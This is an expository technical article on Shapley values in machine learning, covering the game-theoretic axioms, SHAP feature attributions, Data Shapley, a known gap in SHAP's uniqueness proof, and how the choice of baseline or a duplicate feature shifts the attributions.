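# Shapley values for explaining model predictions and valuing training data

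## The Shapley value and its two uses in machine learning

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory that studies what groups of players can achieve and how they might share the proceeds. Economists have since used it to split costs and profits, and political scientists have used it to measure how much power each party holds in a parliament.

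Machine learning researchers have found two further uses for the rule. One divides a model's prediction among the features of the input, which are the separate pieces of information the model takes in, such as a person's age or income. The best-known version is SHAP. The other use, Data Shapley, divides a trained model's performance among the examples it learned from.

The Shapley value is appealing partly because Shapley proved that it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, or axioms. People who apply the rule to models often cite that proof as a reason to trust the resulting numbers. Whether the proof justifies that trust depends on what the axioms require and what they apply to.

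### Players, coalitions and the value function

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$. The value function assigns a number $v(S)$ to each coalition $S$, which can be any subset of the players, including the empty set and $N$ itself. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this number as the amount a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. He also assumed that the players measure their winnings on one scale and can transfer them to each other, as they can with money. By convention, the empty coalition has value $v(\emptyset)=0$.

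When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the coalition's earnings change by

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

This is the player's marginal contribution to $S$. It would make an obvious measure of what the player deserves, except that it depends on who is already there. A second translator adds little to a team that has one and a great deal to a team that has none. Shapley's solution was to let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely, and to pay each player the average of what they add on arrival:

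$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders of the players, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in $\pi$.

Many orders put the same set of players ahead of $i$, so one can group them. If the set $S$ comes first, its members can line up in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ can line up in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. That gives the second form of the formula, which is the one most machine learning papers print:

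$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}w(|S|)\,\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],\qquad\text{where}\quad w(s)=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}.$$

The sum covers every coalition $S$ that leaves out $i$. The factorials give each coalition size the same total weight, however many coalitions of that size there are. The Shapley value is therefore $i$'s average marginal contribution over all coalitions of a given size that leave out $i$, averaged again over every size from 0 to $n-1$.

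### A game with three gloves

Shapley's 1967 paper includes a market in gloves, and its smallest interesting case is a good one to work by hand. Player A owns a left glove. B and C own a right glove each. A pair sells for 1 and odd gloves are worthless, so a coalition earns 1 if it contains A and at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise. Three players can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
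|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

A completes the pair in the four of six orders where A does not come first. B completes it only when A is already there and C is not, which happens in one order.

The subset form gives the same answer. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. A adds nothing to the empty coalition and 1 to each of $\{B\}$, $\{C\}$ and $\{B,C\}$, so its Shapley value is $1/6+1/6+1/3=2/3$. B adds 1 to $\{A\}$ and nothing to the other coalitions, so its Shapley value is 1/6.

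Whether this is the right split depends on what the split is for. In a competitive market the price of the good in oversupply falls to zero, so A would take everything. The core, another standard concept in the field, gives the same result. It contains the divisions that no coalition could improve on by acting alone, and here any payment to C would give A and B a reason to leave and trade by themselves. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, treats the core as a prediction of what free bargaining would produce and the Shapley value as a recommendation about what would be fair. Under the Shapley value the owner of a spare right glove still receives something, though less as the surplus grows. By Shapley's figures, with one left glove and eight right gloves, the left glove's owner receives .889 and each right glove's owner receives .014.

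### The four axioms

The random arrivals are a way to calculate the value, but Shapley's argument for it started from conditions that any fair division should meet. Modern presentations usually list four such conditions.

*Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to $v(N)$, as they do in the glove game, where $2/3+1/6+1/6=1$. The random-order procedure guarantees this because, within any order, each player's contribution starts from the total that the previous player left, so the contributions add up to the full change from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$. (The name is a little misleading because, as Serrano points out, sharing out $v(N)$ is efficient in the economist's sense only if separate groups never lose by merging.) In the literature on explaining models, efficiency is called "completeness" or "local accuracy".

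*Symmetry* requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every coalition, as B and C do. Serrano gives a less obvious example, a parliament of 100 seats where 51 votes pass a law. Two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have a single seat each. A coalition earns 1 if it has a majority. Any two of the three largest parties have a majority, so the party with 5 seats can do exactly what the parties with 46 can do, and all three get 1/3.

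The *dummy* axiom requires a share of zero for a player who adds nothing to any coalition. In the same parliament, the three one-seat parties are dummies because they cannot turn any losing coalition into a winning one. For example, a party with 46 seats still loses with the support of all three, since together they have only 49 votes.

*Additivity* requires that when the value functions of two games with the same players are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. Suppose the glove owners meet again the next day, when B has the left glove and A and C have right ones. The second day's shares are 1/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/6 for C. Over both days, A and B must get 5/6 each and C must get 1/3.

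Shapley proved that exactly one rule, the average over orders given above, satisfies all four axioms. His own list had three axioms, the first of which covered both efficiency and the dummy condition, according to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. This axiom requires that if only the members of some set $T$ affect what any coalition earns, then their shares add up to $v(T)$. Adding an irrelevant player to $T$ leaves that total unchanged, so that player must get nothing.

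The glove game illustrates the idea behind the proof, which starts from a simpler game where a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of some set $R$ and 0 otherwise. Three of the axioms determine each player's share in this simpler game. Players outside $R$ are dummies and get nothing, the members of $R$ are interchangeable, and the total is 1, so each member gets $1/|R|$. The same argument works if the payoff is multiplied by a constant. Shapley observed that every game is a sum of these simple games, some with negative coefficients. The glove game is the simple game for $\{A,B\}$ plus the one for $\{A,C\}$ minus the one for $\{A,B,C\}$, where the last term corrects for counting one sale twice when all three players are present. Additivity then gives A a share of $1/2+1/2-1/3=2/3$ and B a share of $1/2-1/3=1/6$.

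So the result depends heavily on additivity, which extends the answer from the plain games, where almost anyone would agree on it, to all the others. Yet Serrano regards additivity as the axiom least related to fairness, a mathematical property that keeps the solution easy to compute.

None of the four is redundant. If one drops any of them, other rules become possible, and the glove game shows how different they can be:

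- Splitting the total equally gives everyone 1/3. This breaks only the dummy axiom, since in other games it would pay players who add nothing.
- Splitting the total equally among the players who are not dummies also gives everyone 1/3 here. This breaks only additivity.
- Paying everyone their marginal contribution in one fixed order, say A, B, C, hands the whole sum to B. This breaks only symmetry.
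- Averaging marginal contributions with the same weight on every coalition gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. This breaks only efficiency, because the shares add up to 5/4.

The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. H. P. Young replaced additivity and the dummy axiom with monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall when the game changes so that the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) shows that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property. An earlier working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), shows that the dummy axiom follows from these conditions. In a game where every coalition earns zero, symmetry and efficiency force every share to be zero. A dummy in any other game has the same marginal contributions as a player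 in the all-zero game, so monotonicity, applied in both directions, gives the dummy the same share, which is zero.

Many people find Young's version more persuasive because monotonicity seems like a property a fair rule should have. The uniqueness theorem for SHAP also builds on his version.

### Two translations

To use any of this on a model, one has to say who the players are and what a coalition earns. The two applications answer differently:

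| | Explaining a prediction | Valuing training data |
|---|---|---|
| Players | the features of one input | the training examples |
| Coalition $S$ | the features whose values count as known | the examples that go into training |
| $v(S)$ | the model's output when only $S$ is known | the performance of a model trained on $S$ alone |
| $v(N)$ | the actual prediction | the performance of the model trained on everything |
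| $v(\emptyset)$ | the output with no feature known | the performance with no training data |

In both columns $v(\emptyset)$ is usually something other than zero. The shares then add up to the difference $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.

The left-hand column describes the setting of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP. As an invented example, suppose a bank's model uses income and past late payments to predict the risk of default, and predicts 20% for the average applicant and 60% for one particular applicant. If only this applicant's income were known, the output would be 25%, and if only the late payments were known, it would be 45%. Income adds 5 points when it comes first and 15 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 10 points. Late payments add 25 or 35 points, which averages to 30. The two shares add up to the 40-point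 difference between this applicant and the average.

The example's numbers are invented. With a real model, it is unclear what the output "if only income were known" should be, because most models need a value for every feature. Lundberg and Lee defined it as the expected output given the known features. This means averaging over possible values of the missing features, and there is more than one way to take that average.

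The right-hand column comes from *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019). Its opening example has 1,000 patients, each of whom contributes a medical history and a record of whether they developed heart disease. A small neural network learns from these records, and its accuracy on a separate set of patients is the payoff to be divided among the 1,000. Absence is easy to define here, since one can leave out a patient's record and train the network again. The difficulty is the amount of computation, because each coalition needs its own round of training and 1,000 patients form $2^{1000}$ coalitions. In the left-hand column, one trained model serves for all coalitions.

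A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes each record from the full set once and measures how far the accuracy drops. It can undervalue records that can replace each other, as the glove game shows. Without A the total falls from 1 to 0, but without only B or only C it stays at 1, because A can still form a pair with the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives B and C nothing, although A could not have sold a pair without one of them. Similarly, if two patient records are nearly identical, leave-one-out gives each little or no value because the other stays in the set.

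Most of the axioms carry over to data. A record that never changes the model's performance gets zero, and two records with the same effect on every subset get the same value. Additivity has a practical meaning here, because a model's score on a test set is often a sum of its scores on the individual test cases. Ghorbani and Zou argue that a record's value for the whole test set should be the sum of its values for the separate cases. They leave efficiency off their list and state that these three conditions fix the formula up to a constant factor. But the equal-weight average from the glove game satisfies all three and is a different rule, so efficiency is also needed to get the Shapley value.

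Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value as an assessment, made in advance, of a player's prospects in a game. This interpretation does not carry over from economics to either use in machine learning, because a blood pressure reading has no prospects, unlike a glove owner, who could haggle or refuse to sell. The arithmetic does carry over, but no market supplies the value function $v$, so the analyst has to write it. The axioms govern how to divide $v(N)$ once $v$ is given, but not which $v$ to choose.

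### From regression to SHAP and Data Shapley

Treating features as players predates SHAP by about thirty years. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace the idea to work on linear regression by Kruskal in 1987 and by Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001. In that work, the payoff $v(S)$ was the $R^2$ of a regression that used only the predictors in $S$, where $R^2$ is the fraction of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for.

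When two predictors overlap, as a house's floor area and number of rooms do, whichever enters the regression first tends to get most of the credit. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence on the order of entry.

The regression game combines elements of the two later games. Its players are features, as in SHAP, but its payoff is a measure of performance, as in Data Shapley. It describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset and does not explain why the model predicted a particular price for a particular house.

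Štrumbelj and Kononenko used Shapley values to explain single predictions. According to *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020), this work began by retraining the model on every possible subset of the features, which for 20 features means over a million models. A later paper kept the one trained model and averaged its output over values of the absent features, assuming the features were independent and uniformly distributed. In 2016 Datta and colleagues proposed Quantitative Input Influence, which also kept the model fixed but drew each absent feature's value from that feature's distribution in the data. Lundberg and Lee note that the two groups independently arrived at nearly the same sampling procedure.

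SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", followed in 2017. Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting number plus one number for each feature. Three of the six already used Shapley's formula. The others were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour near a given input, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. Lundberg and Lee argued that Shapley values were the only explanations of this form with certain desirable properties, and they introduced faster ways to estimate them and released public software.

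Two years later Ghorbani and Zou, both at Stanford, kept performance as the payoff and made the training examples the players. They partly wanted a way to pay people for the medical or commercial data they supply, which requires deciding how much each person's records were worth to the model. That is much closer to the problem Shapley posed in 1953 than explaining a loan decision is.

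## What the uniqueness theorem does and does not guarantee

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with a theorem that, among explanations of a certain form, only Shapley values have three properties users would want. The theorem is false as printed, but adding back one of Shapley's original axioms repairs it. Even the repaired version takes the value function $v$ as given, which limits what it can guarantee about the model $f$ being explained.

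### Lundberg and Lee's argument

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. Its inputs are zeros and ones, $z'_1,\dots,z'_M$, which record whether each feature is present, and its output is a sum:

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i.$$

The invented loan applicant's income had a share of 10 points and the late payments had a share of 30, so the explanation is $g(z')=20+10z'_1+30z'_2$. With both features present it gives 60, which is the bank model's prediction. With income alone it gives 30, but the bank's model gave 25. When features interact, a plain sum cannot match the model on every coalition, so we have to choose which mismatches to accept.

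A mapping $h_x$ turns each list $z'$ of zeros and ones into an input that the real model can evaluate, so $f(h_x(z'))$ serves as $v(S)$. Lundberg and Lee require three properties.

*Local accuracy*, or efficiency, requires the explanation to match the model when every feature of the actual input is in place.

*Missingness* requires a feature absent from the original input to have a coefficient of zero. For example, if the features record which words occur in a text, a word that does not occur gets no credit. Without this rule, an absent feature's coefficient could be any number and local accuracy would still hold, because the explanation multiplies that coefficient by zero.

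*Consistency* is Young's monotonicity applied to a change of model: a feature's attribution must not fall if none of its marginal contributions falls.

Consistency rules out some reasonable-looking methods. Suppose the bank removes each feature in turn from the full application and rescales the drops so that they add up to the 40 points it wants to explain. Removing income lowers the score by 15 points and removing late payments lowers it by 35, which rescale to 12 and 28. In a second model, income contributes the same amount to every coalition as before, but late payments contribute 10 points more. The drops are then 15 and 45, the total to explain is 50, and income gets 12.5. If the bank replaces the second model with the first, income's attribution falls from 12.5 to 12, although none of its contributions has changed. The Shapley value gives income 10 points in both models.

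Theorem 1 states that for a given mapping $h_x$, the Shapley values are the only coefficients with all three properties. Lundberg and Lee infer that any method in this class that produces different values violates local accuracy or consistency. They apply this to LIME, whose weights are chosen by rules of thumb, and to DeepLIFT, which is locally accurate and so, by their reasoning, cannot be consistent.

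The uniqueness theorem is a strong argument for Shapley values. Explanations usually can't be checked against a known correct answer, so it is hard to show that one set of scores is better than another. Given the theorem, anyone who prefers different scores has to say which property they would give up. As van Batenburg (2025) points out in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, users can also assess the properties instead of the formula itself. One of the reviewers of Lundberg and Lee's paper welcomed a sound framework in a field where most methods had been ad hoc.

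The axioms also determine how to assign credit when a model predicts several quantities at once, such as a panel of medical markers. People usually compute SHAP values for each output separately. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the only way to satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity for all the outputs together. Any rule that moves credit from one output to another violates at least one of these axioms.

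Lundberg and Lee also checked their theory against people's intuitions. In one test, 52 participants read about three men who together earned a dollar for each question the highest scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned \$5. The Shapley value gives them \$3, \$2 and nothing, which was also the participants' most common answer.

The reviewer who had praised the framework thought such cases favoured SHAP, but described one that does not. In that case, a unit in an image network outputs zero unless its input matches some pattern closely enough. When it outputs zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may give positive credit to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative credit to the others, even if the image is random noise. A second reviewer found local accuracy too restrictive.

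### The missing axiom

Young's theorem needs efficiency, monotonicity and symmetry. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry off their list because they believed that consistency implied it, and gave a short proof in their supplement.

Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. The model is $f(x)=x_1x_2x_3$, each feature is 0 or 1, and the task is to explain the output for an input where all three are 1. Suppose that ones are so rare that an absent feature is almost certainly 0. Then a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all three features and practically 0 otherwise, and the Shapley values are 1/3 each. Now credit the features in the fixed order $x_1,x_2,x_3$ instead. The first two add nothing and the third takes the output from 0 to 1, so the attributions are 0, 0 and 1. (If each feature is 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, the exact figures are $\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3$, $\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$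 and $1-\varepsilon$.)

The fixed-order method has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. The attributions add up to the whole change in output, and one can set those of missing features to zero. The method is also consistent, because each attribution is one of the feature's marginal contributions and so cannot fall if none of them falls. Yet it gives three interchangeable features unequal attributions.

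Van Batenburg gives an example with two features. The model's output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. Crediting each feature with the change in output when it enters gives 1 to the first and 2 to the second, although the two are interchangeable. The Shapley value gives each 1.5.

The mistake occurs just before Equation 9 of the supplement, where Lundberg and Lee swap the labels of two features and assume that their attributions swap too. In *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Aaron Fisher identifies the unstated assumption as "anonymity", which means that a feature's name doesn't affect its attribution. Anonymity is stronger than symmetry, so the proof assumes more than it is meant to show.

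Fisher also shows that the three properties allow many other methods. A weighted average of the contributions across the orders is still locally accurate and consistent for any nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In his made-up example, an analyst estimates the chance that a health worker has COVID-19 from a fever, a positive swab and the absence of a dry cough. The estimate starts at 10% and ends at 98%. Fever adds 10 percentage points if the swab result is still unknown, but only 3 to 5 once it is known. With equal weights on all six orders, fever gets about 7 points. But clinics rarely take a swab before checking for fever and a cough, and counting only the two orders where the swab comes last gives fever 10 points.

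Adding symmetry to the list makes the theorem true, but symmetry can conflict with missingness if it also covers features that the input lacks. A missing feature might be interchangeable with a present one, and then both would have to get zero, even if the present feature accounts for the whole prediction. Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry and consistency to the features that are present, and proves that the Shapley values are the only explanation that satisfies these two conditions along with local accuracy and missingness. He also corrects the formula printed under Theorem 1, which uses weights for coalitions without feature $i$, although its sum needs weights for coalitions that contain it. As printed, the formula is not locally accurate. Fisher reports that Lundberg and Lee list this misprint in an errata document.

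Fisher discussed his comment with the SHAP authors and thanks Lundberg for his help, but they do not seem to have published a reply on symmetry. The original claim has continued to appear. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) called SHAP values "the unique consistent and locally accurate attribution values", and some introductions for practitioners still derive symmetry from consistency. Others have dropped the error without comment. Biccari and colleagues, for instance, credit the 2017 paper with a uniqueness result that includes symmetry.

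For most users the correction changes little, because few would want to treat interchangeable features differently. But it weakens the inference about other methods. DeepLIFT's local accuracy no longer proves that it is inconsistent, since it could violate symmetry instead. Whether to require symmetry is also a real choice when the analyst knows something about the order of events. Fisher notes that in a cooperative game one can subtract the cost of recruiting a player from the team's earnings, after which the order of recruitment hardly matters. Here, one can't subtract the cost of a swab from the prediction, because the cost is in dollars and the prediction is a probability.

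### One theorem, many value functions

The repaired theorem still does not specify how to choose $v$. Lundberg and Lee's paper contains three versions. The first defines $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features. The second simplifies this by assuming that the features are independent, and the third also assumes that the model is linear, so that each absent feature can be replaced with its average. When those assumptions fail, the three versions are different games with different Shapley values, and the theorem applies equally to each.

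A small example that Sundararajan and Najmi use for a related point shows how far the answers can diverge. A model multiplies two features, each 0 or 1. In the data the two always agree, and half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. There are several ways to fill in absent features:

| Absent features come from | Output with no feature known | Output with one feature known | Shapley value of each feature |
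|---|---|---|---|
| the fixed input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a random row of the data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a separate random draw for each feature | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

All three rows satisfy every axiom, even though they disagree about the total to divide as well as the shares. (Drawing the absent feature in light of the known one would define yet another game.)

The choice of baseline can also change which feature looks more important. Suppose the model is $x+y$, the two features are independent, and each is either 1 or 2. Half the population has $x=2$, and 90% has $y=2$. For a person with $x=2$ and $y=2$, comparing with the fixed input (1, 1) gives each feature a Shapley value of 1. Comparing with the population average gives 0.5 to $x$ and 0.1 to $y$.

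The second answer satisfies symmetry even though the model treats $x$ and $y$ identically, because the axiom applies to $v$, which depends on the population as well as the model. Learning that $y=2$ changes the expected output very little, because nearly everyone has $y=2$. The answer is sensible if the question is how unusual the person is, but it could mislead someone who expects symmetry to give equal credit to features with equal roles in the model. The dummy axiom has the same limitation. It guarantees zero credit to a feature that never changes $v$, but with some value functions, a feature that the model ignores can change $v$.

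Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of Shapley values makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That goes a little too far, because once the analyst has fixed a value function $v$, the theorem does rule out every other way of dividing the total. But the theorem alone cannot justify a SHAP value, since the analyst also has to defend the choice of $v$. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) draws a more constructive conclusion from the same point. It attributes SHAP's known failures to the value functions in use and proposes a new one, while keeping Shapley's formula.

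The guarantee also depends on applying the formula to the model as a whole. Deep SHAP, a fast method for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, works through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this makes the result depend on how the network computes its output. In the earlier example of the product of three features, suppose all three are 1 and the reference input is all zeros. If the network computes $x_1x_2$ first and then multiplies by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives attributions of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it computes $x_2x_3$ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, whose Shapley values are 1/3 each.

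### Axioms about the model itself

One response is to state the axioms directly in terms of $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi do this for a method they call Baseline Shapley, which compares the input $x$ with a single reference input $r$. Present features take their values from $x$ and absent ones take theirs from $r$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,r_{N\setminus S}).$$

A dummy is now a feature the model never uses, and its Shapley value is always zero. Symmetry applies when the model treats two features alike and the two have equal values in $x$ and equal values in $r$.

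With continuous features, these restated axioms no longer determine a unique method. Baseline Shapley evaluates the model only at inputs that combine values from $x$ and $r$, but other methods also depend on the model's output at values in between, and infinitely many of them satisfy the four classic axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore add two more axioms.

*Affine scale invariance* requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change and the model changes to match. A temperature should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

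*Demand monotonicity* requires that if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature's value, with everything else fixed, does not lower its attribution. The name comes from cost sharing in economics, where the feature's value corresponds to the amount of a service that a customer demands.

The proof turns the explanation problem into a cost-sharing problem, for which economists already had a uniqueness theorem. Scale invariance lets us shift and flip the features so that the reference input is zero and no value in $x$ is negative. Linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity, lets us write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. Each function is like a cost that grows with demand, and the economists' theorem determines how to share it.

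The economists' theorem includes efficiency as a condition, but Sundararajan and Najmi's final statement omits it. The condition is necessary because a method that gives every feature zero satisfies all the other axioms. The omission looks like an oversight in presentation, since they describe efficiency elsewhere as part of framing the problem.

Unlike SHAP, Baseline Shapley thus has a uniqueness theorem that also covers the step from $f$ to $v$. But Integrated Gradients, a rival method, has one too. It moves from $r$ to $x$ in a straight line, changing all the features together, and adds up each feature's effect along the way. It is the only efficient method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, scale invariance and *proportionality*. Proportionality requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the reference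 input is zero.

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients disagree even on a model as simple as $(x_1+x_2)^3$. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (5, 1), the output rises from 0 to 216. Baseline Shapley gives 170 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$. Integrated Gradients gives them 180 and 36, in the same 5-to-1 ratio as their values. Choosing between the methods means choosing between demand monotonicity and proportionality, and most people have no strong intuition about either. The theorems also don't determine which reference input to use, because both hold for any $r$.

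### Is additivity reasonable?

Game theorists have questioned additivity more than any other axiom. Kumar and colleagues quote a 1994 textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein that calls it "mathematically convenient" but harder to justify than the other axioms, because the sum of two games often means very little. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, similarly argues that there is no obvious reason to expect the importance of a model's features to be additive when those features interact.

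Lundberg and Lee's list of properties does not include additivity. However, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, symmetry and consistency together, and the Shapley value is additive. Anyone who rejects additivity therefore has to reject at least one of those three properties.

Additivity is worth keeping because sums of models are common in machine learning. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees. Additivity ensures that a feature's credit in the forest is the average of its credit in the trees, as long as the players and the reference data stay the same.

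Kumar and colleagues show that linear models need additivity too. If $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$ and the features are independent, feature $i$ contributes the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-E[X_i]).$$

Suppose a model prices houses at \$2,000 per square metre of floor area plus \$500 per tree in the garden. For a house with 20 more square metres and two more trees than average, the Shapley values are \$40,000 for area and \$1,000 for trees, which is surely right. Without additivity, the other axioms would also allow an equal split among the features that are not dummies, as in the glove game, which would give area and trees \$20,500 each.

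However, the Shapley value itself produces equal splits for some models that are not linear. Kumar and colleagues consider the product $f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d$, where the features are independent and each has a mean of zero. The expected output when only the features in $S$ are known is

$$v(S)=\prod_{j\in S}x_j\prod_{j\notin S}E[X_j].$$

If any feature is absent, the second product contains a zero, so $v(S)=0$ for every coalition except the full one. In each ordering, the feature added last therefore gets all the credit. Each feature is last in $1/d$ of the orderings, so its Shapley value is $f(x)/d$, whatever value the feature takes.

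With three features at 100, 0.1 and 1, for example, the output is 10 and each feature gets 3.33. This answer is defensible because setting any of the three to its average would reduce the output to zero, so all are equally indispensable. But it is useless for finding which change would affect the prediction most. Adding 0.1 to the second feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by 0.1%. Kumar and colleagues argue that, for this purpose, Shapley values are as uninformative about such a model as the equal split is about a linear one.

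The exact tie depends on the means being zero. If two independent features have means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the input differs from them by $d_1$ and $d_2$, then the product $x_1x_2$ gives the first feature a Shapley value of

$$\phi_1=d_1m_2+\tfrac{1}{2}d_1d_2.$$

The first term is the effect of changing $x_1$ alone. The second is half of the interaction, which is the part of the change that occurs only when both features change. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the interaction is the entire change. When the features also have separate effects, the Shapley value adds half of the interaction to each one, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell the two parts apart. A later impossibility theorem supports the more general claim that additivity and efficiency limit what attributions can reveal about a model's behaviour.

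### Fair credit and feature selection

People also use Shapley values to decide which features to keep in a model. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use simple invented games in *Shapley values for feature selection* to argue that the axioms can work against this goal.

Lundberg and Lee's story of the three men shows how Shapley values can mislead when used for selection. The man with 5 right answers would have earned the full \$5 alone, so the smallest team that earns as much contains only him. Yet the man with 4 right answers has a Shapley value of \$2, because he adds \$4 in the orders where he arrives before the man with 5. This is a reasonable way to share the money, and it was the participants' most common answer, but it is the wrong guide to whom to hire. Symmetry causes a similar problem with duplicates, since it gives two identical features the same credit when a selector should keep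 one and drop the other.

The mismatch arises partly because feature selection must return a set of features, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature a number. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, find that feature selection methods have properties similar to the symmetry and dummy axioms, but none similar to efficiency or additivity. These properties are too weak to single out one method, so feature selection has no counterpart to Shapley's theorem.

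Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, score each feature by its smallest marginal contribution instead of its average one. In one of their examples, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome, and a coalition's value measures how well its features predict that outcome. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add nothing. Their Shapley values are still 1/3 and 5/6, against 11/6 for $X_3$, because each can improve the prediction when it is added before $X_3$. The smallest contributions of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0, 0 and 1.

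This minimum is provably zero exactly when a feature is redundant given all the others, as long as a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing it. The product of zero-mean features does not meet this condition. Each feature adds nothing until all the others are present, so its minimum is zero even though the prediction fails without it.

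## Choosing the players and the reference input

Shapley's axioms apply to a prediction only after someone has chosen which parts of the input count as players and which reference input supplies values for absent players. Either choice can change which feature gets the most credit, even though the model and its prediction stay the same.

### The effect of a duplicate feature

If C leaves the glove market, A and B get 1/2 each, because each completes the pair in one of the two orders. With C present, A got 2/3 and the other two got 1/6 each. Adding a spare right glove therefore moves 1/6 from the owners of right gloves to A without changing the total. This is reasonable in a market, because B now has a competitor, but that reason doesn't apply when the addition is a column of data that duplicates another.

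Kumar and colleagues derive the effect for any model with two features, A and B, and a third feature C that always equals B. They assume that knowing C is as good as knowing B and that knowing both adds nothing, which is true if one infers absent values from the present ones. Write $\Delta(i,S)$ for the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. With A and B as the only players, the Shapley values are

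$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\Delta(A,\emptyset)+\tfrac12\Delta(A,\{B\}),\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12\Delta(B,\emptyset)+\tfrac12\Delta(B,\{A\}).$$

With C as a third player, they become

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\Delta(A,\emptyset)+\tfrac23\Delta(A,\{B\}),\qquad \phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13\Delta(B,\emptyset)+\tfrac16\Delta(B,\{A\}).$$

The weights change because A now comes before both copies in only a third of the orders, and because B adds something only when it comes before C. A's share changes by $\tfrac16[\Delta(A,\{B\})-\Delta(A,\emptyset)]$, so the duplicate raises A's share if A contributes more alongside B than alone, and lowers it if A contributes less. If the two features don't interact, A keeps its share and the copies split B's old share.

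In the invented loan example, income got 10 points and late payments got 30. If the bank buys the same record of late payments from a second agency, income's share rises to 11.7 points and each copy of the record gets 14.2. With three copies, income would rank first with 12.5 points and each copy would get 9.2, although the bank has learned nothing new about the applicant.

Kumar and colleagues point out that this affects fairness audits. Suppose B is a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, and C is an innocuous one that matches it perfectly. If B accounts for 12 points of a prediction and doesn't interact with anything, an auditor who lists only B will report 12 points for it, while an auditor who lists both will report 6 for B. Both auditors have calculated correctly for what is effectively the same model.

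One remedy, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a proposal by Frye and colleagues, is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If C is a consequence of B, it always comes after B and gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues add that the other shares then return to what they were without C, but this depends on how the remaining orders are weighted. In the glove game, B comes before C in three of the six orders. Weighting those three equally gives A 2/3, B 1/3 and C nothing, so A still gets more than it would without C.

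### Grouping features

A simpler remedy is to treat B and C as one player who brings both gloves, which returns A's share to 1/2. The grouping has to happen before the calculation, because the Shapley value of a group is generally not the sum of its members' Shapley values. B and C get 1/6 each as individuals, a total of 1/3, but as a group they get 1/2.

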